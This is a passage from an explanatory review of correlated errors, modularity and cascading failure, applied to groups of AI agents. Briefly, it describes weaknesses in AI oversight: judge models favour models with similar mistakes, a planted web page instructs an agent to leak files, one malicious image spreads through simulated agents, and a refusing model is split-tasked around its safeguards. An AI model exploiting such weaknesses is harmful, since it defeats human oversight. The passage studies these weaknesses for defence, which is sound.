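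Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because a faulty answer key makes good models appear wrong on the same question. But faulty keys probably don't explain most of it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated job applicants who need only one success, an interview at any firm. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An applicant's chance of getting at least one interview from these 20 firms was roughly the same as from five or six firms that ranked independently. Part of the overlap could be legitimate, since accurate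 recruiters would also agree about who is unsuited to a job.

To compare models of different accuracy, researchers have to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use the measure

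κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. With four options, chance agreement for the two 90%-accurate models is 81.3%. If their observed agreement is 90%, κ is about 0.46.

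Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the comparison paired only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason. The study covers multiple-choice tests and models from 2024 and earlier, and it cannot show what causes the similarity.

The finding matters for systems in which one model checks another. Nine judge models in the same study marked written answers without seeing the correct ones, and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A checker therefore adds less protection than its accuracy suggests, and the gap may grow as models improve.

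In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for correlated copies to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

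Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed on many items, so the task probably exaggerates the problem. In a cleaner test, which asked which of two responses was better, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member scored 95.5%. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

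Pairwise correlations between models' errors, even when measured accurately, do not determine how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If either exactly one model or all three are wrong on each question, with the four possible cases equally common, the majority is right 75% of the time. If instead either exactly two are wrong or none is, again with four equally common cases, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

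Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a related result about the rate at which every model in a group is wrong on the same problem. This rate cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations, and it limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, because such a method must fail when all of them are wrong. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best prediction from their pairwise correlations was 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But if the models had failed independently, there would have been almost no problems that all 67 got wrong.

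Groups usually fall well short of that ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. A lawyer who could recognise a correct answer on sight would therefore gain a lot from consulting all 15, but one who could only count votes would do better with the best model.

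### Identical and mixed groups of agents

If the problem is that copies are too similar, mixing different agents should help. Yang, Qu and colleagues studied this in theory and by experiment in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (ICLR, 2026).

The theory begins with a limit on information. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z₁, …, Zₙ the agents' outputs. The uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known is H(Y|X), measured in bits. The outputs can remove at most that much uncertainty:

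I(Z₁, …, Zₙ; Y | X) ≤ H(Y|X)

For example, if four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits, and agents can supply at most two bits of information about which answer is right. This limit is the same for any number of agents, so it does not explain why some groups stop improving earlier than others.

Yang and colleagues define the number of effective channels, K, as the number of non-redundant sources of information in the agents' outputs. In their model, each channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece of missing evidence, so the share of the uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 0.5, one channel leaves at most half of the uncertainty, two leave a quarter and four leave about 6%. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way count as one channel. The model assumes that channels find evidence independently, which real agents often don't do.

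The experiments tested three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. Groups of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Agents in the identical groups all had the same model and instructions, while those in the most varied groups had different models and personas, such as a mathematician and a logician.

Two fully varied agents scored higher on average than 16 identical ones, with 67.7% against 65.3% under voting and 67.9% against 65.5% under debate. Identical groups gained little beyond about four agents, while mixed groups kept improving up to about eight. The best fully varied groups reached about 77%.

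The scores for groups of identical models are averages over the three models, so they include groups built entirely from the weakest one. The comparison therefore shows that a mixed group beats copies of an average model, but not whether it would beat copies of the best model. In Kohli's experiment, the best judge alone usually beat the mixed panel.

Differences in what agents write also poorly predict differences in their mistakes. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels by converting each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how many different directions the outputs span. On ARC, a set of school science questions, giving the voters different personas raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models raised the estimate only to 1.25 but accuracy to 83.8%. Personas seem to have changed the agents'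 explanations more than their mistakes.

### Copies that act alike at the same moment

In all these cases, similar copies at worst add nothing or outvote a better answer. They can do more harm when they draw on the same resource. The variance formula applies here too. If 100 agents place varying demands on a server independently, the total demand fluctuates, relative to its average, a tenth as much as a single agent's demand does. With a correlation of 0.3 between agents, it fluctuates more than half as much, and if the agents act in unison, it fluctuates just as much.

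Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples of such conformity. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separately named copy of the code, and 18 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

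The most extreme result came from a shared job queue with limited capacity, where the agents had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Retrying is a sensible response to a busy queue for a single agent, but adding more agents that do it makes the queue less reliable for everyone, even if each agent works perfectly. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

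These were experiments designed to study coordination, and the queue figures come from a single run. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Different histories should help most with arbitrary choices, such as a branch name or when to retry a request. They may help less with mistakes that come from training, since models from different companies already share many of those.

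## Modular design, tight coupling and the spread of shocks

Mixing different models removes only some of the mistakes that agents share. Builders can also arrange components so that a failure in one group does little harm to the others. Most of the evidence on this comes from engineering, banking and network theory, and mainly concerns reliability, meaning how much of a system keeps working after part of it fails.

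### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained the advantage of modularity with a parable. Tempus and Hora both make watches from 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora first joins ten parts into a unit that holds together by itself, then joins ten units into a larger one, and then joins ten of those into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

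Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added. Tempus completes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but about nine in ten attempts at each assembly succeed.

If the chance of an interruption is p, the average number of steps needed to join n parts without a break is

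((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10 and each assembly takes 10.6 steps, so a watch takes about 1,174. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rough estimate was 4,000 because he counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is the number lost when an attempt is interrupted. Most of Hora's attempts run to the full ten steps.

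The advantage depends heavily on how common interruptions are.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch, one piece | Steps per watch, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

In the last row, Hora is slower because joining the units takes 110 extra steps. Modular design adds a fixed amount of work, so it saves time only when disturbances are frequent relative to the length of the job. Engineers face the same trade-off when they decide how often to save a checkpoint during training.

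Modules save even more work if someone can test each one separately. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

### How modules slow a disturbance

To describe how parts behave once they are joined, Simon also imagined a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every ten minutes, while differences between rooms halve every ten hours. After an hour, less than 2% of the original difference between cubicles in the same room remains, compared with 93% of the difference between rooms. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over short periods each room behaves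 almost independently, and over long periods the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures.

Modular design weakens the argument that a controller can't keep up with the growing number of interactions. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs. If they work in 100 groups of ten, and each group affects the others only through one overall quantity, the controller has to consider 4,500 pairs within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, about 2% of the original number.

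The thick walls delay the heat but don't stop it, so an uncorrected disturbance still reaches the whole building. Modularity in this sense allows more time for a repair. Grilli and colleagues tested a different benefit, whether modules help an ecosystem return to balance, and found that they only sometimes do.

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, though common in nature. He also noted that although most industries depend strongly on only a few others, consumer spending is closely linked to nearly all of them. A base model that every group of agents uses could link the groups in the same way. Even if they exchanged few messages, they might all change their behaviour on the day the developer updated the model.

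### Accidents in complex, fast-moving systems

Charles Perrow studied systems whose parts affect one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make serious accidents inevitable in some technologies, however carefully people run them.

Interactive complexity means that components affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see at the time. For example, a leak from one machine might short-circuit the controls of another nearby. Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, means that components affect each other quickly as well as strongly. Each event triggers the next in a fixed order, with no slack in which to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely stops the teaching in another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so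 several small failures can combine before anyone understands what is happening.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators, misled about how much water was in the reactor, cut back the emergency cooling.

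Several of the parts that failed or misled people in this accident were there for safety. Perrow concluded that safety devices can cause accidents, because each adds new interactions and can give operators false confidence. The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

He also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate surprises and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and immediate obedience because there is no time for discussion. An organisation running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled can't fully meet both needs.

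Perrow's evidence consists of case histories, which show convincingly how safety devices can contribute to an accident but not how many accidents the same devices prevented. Perrow also gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, which makes the theory difficult to test. A critic can't easily find a counterexample if analysts decide how tightly coupled a plant was only after seeing whether it had an accident.

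### When redundancy backfires

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for such accidents in the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a demanding test, because the record seemed to favour the opposite view. He described many close calls, some involving backup systems.

The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications with the station failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four nuclear bombs on board. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, just as they would in a real attack.

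In a 2004 paper, Sagan set out three ways in which redundancy can backfire. The first is that an additional component may cause the whole system to fail. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine stops on one flight in 1,000, and each explodes and destroys the aircraft on two flights in a million. An aircraft with one engine is lost on about 1,002 flights in a million. A second engine reduces this to about five, but a third raises it to about six and a fourth to about eight, because each engine after the second adds more risk of an explosion than it removes from the risk of losing all power.

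People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. If one inspector misses 10% of faults, two equally careful and independent inspectors miss 1%. If each misses 35% because the other is there, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful inspector. The same could happen to language models, and researchers could test this by telling a reviewing agent that another reviewer will follow and measuring whether it finds fewer errors.

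Finally, an organisation may use a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA accepted damage to the primary seals in its rocket boosters partly because each primary seal had a backup.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, had reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, aircraft land seconds apart among fuel and weapons. Crews train constantly and check each other's work. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Their work suggests that an organisation can combine central rules with local initiative, which Perrow thought largely impossible.

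Because the research studied organisations that had succeeded, it can't show how often the same practices fail elsewhere. Aircraft carriers also have more slack than a reactor, since a pilot who can't land can usually circle and try again. But the research does indicate that redundancy helps only if someone who notices a problem can stop the work. Xie and colleagues' experiments with agents support this, since a program that detected false claims but didn't block them was almost useless.

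### How links both absorb and spread losses

The same link between components can help or harm them, as loans between banks can. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. If there are many lenders, each loses a little, but more of them are affected. Economists therefore disagreed about whether dense lending networks protect banks or endanger them.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the answer depends on the size of the loss. In their model, each of n banks earns a from its investments. It must first pay v to outside creditors such as depositors, and then repays the other banks. A healthy bank has a − v to spare, so the whole network can absorb a loss of up to

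n(a − v)

without hurting depositors. Below this threshold, the safest network is one in which every bank borrows equally from every other, provided that the debts between banks are fairly large. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other. Above the threshold, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and both do worse than a network whose groups have only weak ties to one another.

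An example with four banks shows why. Each bank earns 12, owes depositors 10, owes other banks 10 and is owed 10 by other banks, so each has 2 to spare. The threshold is 8. One bank then suffers a loss.

| Loss at one bank | Failures if all four are linked | Failures in a ring | Failures in two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After a loss of 7, the affected bank can repay only 5 of the 10 it owes other banks. If all four banks are linked to each other, the three lenders split the shortfall of 5, and each loses 1.67, which its spare 2 covers. In the ring, a single lender takes the whole shortfall. It uses its spare 2 and passes on 3, the next bank passes on 1, and only the fourth can pay in full.

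A loss of 11 is more than all four banks can cover. The affected bank pays the others nothing, and if all four are linked, they all fail. If they are split into two separate pairs, the affected bank and its partner fail but the other pair loses nothing. This modular design saves two banks but increases the losses of the affected bank's depositors, who lose 7 in the paired network and only 3 in the fully connected one, where the other banks absorb more of the loss.

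The strength of the links also matters. If each bank owed the others 5 instead of 10, a loss of 11 would bring down only the bank that suffered it in the fully connected network. The proof also shows that raising all debts between banks by the same factor always makes the network more fragile.

To find which banks are in danger after a large loss, Acemoglu and colleagues define a "harmonic distance". A random walk starts at one bank and repeatedly moves to one of the current bank's borrowers, with larger borrowers more likely to be chosen. The harmonic distance is the average number of moves needed to reach the bank that suffered the loss. In the four-bank example with debts of 10, every bank closer than five moves fails. The distance is three for every bank in the fully connected network, so they all fail. In the divided network, the walk can't reach the affected bank from the other pair,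 so that pair is safe. A loss is most dangerous at the bank closest to all the others by this measure, which may not be the bank that ranks highest on common measures of network importance.

Several simultaneous losses act like one larger loss. When two banks are affected, the threshold for each loss falls by half. *From Local Errors to System Failures* similarly found that an error did far more damage when every agent received it. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has measured an agent's spare capacity to absorb errors.

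The switch at the threshold depends on banks repaying their own debts in full even when they receive slightly less than they expected, which stops a small loss from spreading. If every bank passed on a fixed share of any gain or loss, the ring would be as stable as any other network in which all banks have equal debts and claims. Agents probably fall between these cases, because they respond unevenly to small changes in a message.

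### Banks that diversify in the same way

Robert May, whose stability condition had changed ecologists' thinking, later applied similar ideas to finance. In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011), he and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, each bank had made itself safer by holding a wider range of investments, but the whole system had become more fragile because the banks all held much the same range.

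In a simple example, two investments each have a 10% chance of losing 10 in a year and a 1% chance of losing 20, and a bank fails if it loses 10 or more. If each of two banks holds a different investment, each fails 11% of the time and both fail together 1.2% of the time. If each holds half of both investments, a bank fails only when one investment loses 20 or both lose 10. Diversification therefore cuts each bank's risk of failure from 11% to about 3%, but it raises the risk of both failing from 1.2% to about 3%, because the banks now always fail together.

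Haldane and May recommended a more modular banking system and larger reserves, especially for the banks whose failure would spread furthest. They based these recommendations on simple models and an analogy with ecosystems, and did not test the policies. Their analysis suggests a risk in giving every AI agent the same wide selection of sources. Each agent might make fewer mistakes, but one false entry in a popular source could mislead them all.

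### Networks that depend on each other

Collapse can be much more sudden when two networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of power stations and the computers that control them. The failure of one station can shut down computers, and their failure shuts down more stations, until more than half of the system has no power.

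In an earlier paper with the same title, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how much damage two interdependent networks can survive. In their model, each component in one network depends on one component in the other, and the links inside each network are random. A component works only if it and its partner each belong to the large connected core of their own network.

Suppose each component has an average of k links and a random fraction p of components survives an initial failure. Let S be the fraction that still works in the end. The chance that none of a component's links leads to the core is e^(−kS), so for a single network

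S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

For two interdependent networks, a component has to meet the condition in both:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

Because of the square, two interdependent networks with four links per component collapse completely if 39% of their components fail at the start, while a single network keeps a connected core until about 75% are gone. The interdependent networks seem fairly healthy just before that point. If 38% of the components fail, a core with 37% of the original number survives.

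The collapse can also slow down before it is complete. If 40% of components fail at the start, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the next four stages. It then falls by only one or two percentage points per stage for several stages, then falls faster again until it reaches zero. An operator who saw the losses slowing might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

More links inside each network help interdependent networks hold together. Two interdependent networks need at least 2.46 links per component on average to hold together even without an initial failure, while a single network needs only one. Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they become a weakness in interdependent networks because a hub can stop working when its partner in the other network has few links and is easily cut off. When the average number of links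 stays the same, a network with hubs also has more of these poorly connected components.

The model is more fragile than most real systems because it has no backup power and every component depends on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found in 2010 that if few enough components depend on the other network, the networks fail gradually instead of suddenly. The model would be most relevant to AI if agents managed the data centres that run them. Being able to restart the machines manually would then remove some of the dependence.

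### What researchers conclude about groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies many of these ideas to AI. It distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail: agents with the same goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. It also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects and "destabilising dynamics", in which agents that adapt to each other produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour.

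The report's clearest evidence that errors spread through a network comes from its own small experiment. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article eight times, in styles such as one for teenagers, working each time from the previous rewrite. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the original articles but fewer than 60% from the eighth rewrites, which is equivalent to losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite.

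This is good evidence that repeated rewriting loses information, but the models are old and the chain had no checks. Each rewriter also saw only the previous version. Bu and colleagues' pipeline kept much more of its accuracy when the later agents could read the original problem, so giving every rewriter the original article would probably reduce the loss.

Deliberate attacks can spread faster. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Gu and co-authors that simulated up to a million agents able to read images. One malicious image was enough to compromise the whole population, and the number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the population's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, compromising 1,000 agents takes about ten steps and compromising a million takes about 20. A larger population therefore gives defenders little extra time, unless it is divided into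 groups that rarely communicate.

The report's main example of runaway feedback is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The event supports Perrow's point about speed, because the programs acted faster than people could respond. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped by stopping trading in an important stock-index contract for only five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover.

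Two components are enough to produce runaway feedback. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program repeatedly set its price to 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other program set its price to about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $50 book would reach about $24 million after 55 rounds. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase.

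Hammond and colleagues link the number of agents to instability most directly in their warning about chaos. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), which they cite, analysed players who learn by repeatedly playing a game with random payoffs. As the number of players grew, the range of conditions under which their strategies settled down shrank towards zero. But the players in such studies are simple learning rules, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in leading AI systems. Most current agents also don't retrain themselves after every interaction, so it isn't clear that the result applies to them.

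Other warnings about large groups rest on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who expects people to lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another comment describes multi-agent systems mainly as a factor that worsens other risks. These opinions are useful for deciding what to study, but they don't measure how often agents fail.

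### The case for bounded agents

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from some of the same theory. They argue that developers should build systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities, instead of always making a single model more capable. Each agent would have a narrow job, a fixed set of tools and data, and a defined format for its messages.

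The proposal would limit harm by separating capabilities that are dangerous in combination. An office assistant that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company is a security risk, because a malicious page could instruct it to send out the files. Hyland and colleagues would not give all three capabilities to the same agent. They also expect narrow agents to be easier to test, and failures easier to trace, because people can inspect messages between agents more easily than the internal workings of a large model.

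Dividing the powers among three agents protects the system only if the messages between them are also limited. If the agent that reads the web can send any text to the one that reads the files, and that agent can send any text to the one that writes emails, the malicious instruction can still pass from one to the next. To prevent this, the system might allow the web agent to return only a date or a price, for example.

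There is also evidence that safe components can form a harmful system. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that a person can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that doesn't. The person gives the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the job and the weaker one the rest. The combination succeeded at some harmful tasks much more often than either model alone. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say developers must test the whole system as well as each agent.

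They also see that an orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow powers, having several check each other, and passing important decisions to people. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes a similar difficulty with a central monitor that limits spending and stops runaway activity. Such a monitor can prevent cascades, but it slows the agents down and may become a single point of failure. The survey's compromise is to let agents work independently and keep a central "circuit breaker" for emergencies, much as stock exchanges do. This partly avoids Perrow's conflict over authority, since the centre only has to decide when to stop the agents.

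The position paper reports no new experiments and relies on other researchers' results and on comparisons with cells, companies and markets. Those comparisons show that modular systems can work, but not that they are safer than the alternatives, and markets sometimes crash. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that dividing a task into small steps makes errors easier to correct. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle is a strong example, though it was unusually easy to divide.

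Hyland and colleagues accept that a single agent may do better on tasks that need one continuous line of reasoning. They also warn that agents with the same training data or tools may fail together, which would remove much of the benefit of using several. In their view, the most important open problem is to predict when a group of agents will outperform a single system with the same computing power, memory, information and tolerance for risk.

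A direct test of modular design would keep the agents and the compute the same and change only which agents can message each other. One version would link all the agents, and the other would divide them into groups that exchange short, checked summaries. Researchers could plant errors of increasing size, in one agent and in several. If agents behave like the banks in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the fully linked version will do better with small errors and the divided one with large errors.

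## What happens to task performance as agents are added

Researchers have given the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents, and compared how many each completes. These experiments provide more direct evidence about groups of agents than analogies to banks and nuclear reactors do. Most measure reliability, and a few also report consistency from run to run.

Early results, such as those in *More Agents Is All You Need* (Junyou Li and co-authors, 2024), favoured bigger teams. Chen Qian and co-authors scaled a network to hundreds of agents and beyond, and found that performance rose along an S-shaped curve before levelling off. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the success rate rose with team size and reached 89% with five agents.

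A HumanEval exercise gives the model everything it needs at the start, so several agents can answer separately and outvote one that is wrong. An agent that browses the web or repairs a large program works in many steps, and its mistakes change what it sees next. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested whether teams of agents still have an advantage on such multi-step tasks.

### One agent against four kinds of team

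The study covers 260 configurations, each combining one of six benchmarks, one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and one of five arrangements of agents. Ten of the 270 possible configurations are missing because Anthropic retired one of the models before the last two benchmarks were run. The five arrangements were a single agent and the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. Teams typically had three working agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised and hybrid versions. Every configuration had the same tools and task instructions.

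The table shows average results for a single agent and how much they changed with two of the four kinds of team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | a junior analyst's research questions | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
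| Terminal-Bench | technical jobs on a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench | office jobs such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). Hybrid teams lost least on PlanCraft, but still lost 39.1%.

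Records of the runs show why the financial and Minecraft tasks had such different results. A single agent studying a company merger works through news, filings and market data one after another, and runs out of steps before it has looked at any of them in depth. A team can read all three at once. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary as a separate job, because the recipe takes one look-up and every agent can see the inventory.

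Across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team, the average change in task performance was −0.3%. The average is close to zero because large gains and large losses nearly cancel out, with 95% of the results between −58.7% and +77.2%. It also depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Without Finance Agent, the average would be about −15%.

The independent teams' poor performance in this study is not evidence against redundancy, because the final program joined the three agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Using three agents this way creates more chances for error without providing a way to remove errors.

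The compute match is also only partial. Teams and single agents had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average, but a centralised team achieved only about a third as much success per token as a single agent. Since their success rates were nearly the same, the team must have used about three times as many tokens in all. This makes the losses in the table stronger evidence that adding agents hurts performance, and the gains slightly weaker evidence that it helps.

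### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict when a team helps. They fitted an equation to all 260 results, using the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. In this equation, the effect of having more agents is roughly proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is positive when P is low and negative when P is high. It reaches zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. If one agent already succeeds more often than that, the rule predicts that a team will do worse.

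Intuitively, we might expect something like this because teammates have much more to fix when an agent usually fails than when it usually succeeds, while coordinating takes about the same effort in both cases.

The position of the threshold is uncertain. The 95% range for the figure of 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to about 0.7 above it. The equation also covers only systems of one to four agents, so it compares working alone with working in a small team and can't be used to predict the effect of a tenth agent.

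The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the researchers suggest. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if no real effect exists, and values below 0.05 usually count as statistically significant. The term behind the threshold, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents, has p = 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent. But results from the same benchmark are related, and a test that allows for this gives p = 0.105.

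Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold their most robust finding, because single-agent success passes the stricter test with p = 0.004. The positive coefficient for single-agent success by itself indicates that configurations tend to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. That is unsurprising, and it is not evidence that teams stop being useful.

The 45% rule has better support on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Even here, some of the agreement may be luck, because each configuration had only 20 tasks and its success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A lucky score makes a single agent more likely to land above 45% and also makes any team look worse by comparison.

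Three newer models fit the general pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The models with more room to improve gained much more. The equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was best for none. The equation had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held out from the original data.

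The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". This is a sensible way to use it, because the threshold doesn't hold on every benchmark. On WorkBench, single agents succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still improved on them.

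### What the 17.2 figure measures

The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, which are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often. The factors therefore can't be the number of times more mistakes a team makes than a single agent, though people often read them that way.

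Kim and colleagues use the term for two different quantities. At the level of tasks, error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A = (1 − team's success rate)/(1 − single agent's success rate)

The paper reports values of about 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time, and almost exactly 1 for the other teams.

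The values of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. The researchers based them on token counts from execution traces, the records of everything the agents wrote and did. It is unclear exactly what this measures in an independent team, whose members never communicate. When the researchers sorted errors by type, they found no coordination failures in independent teams.

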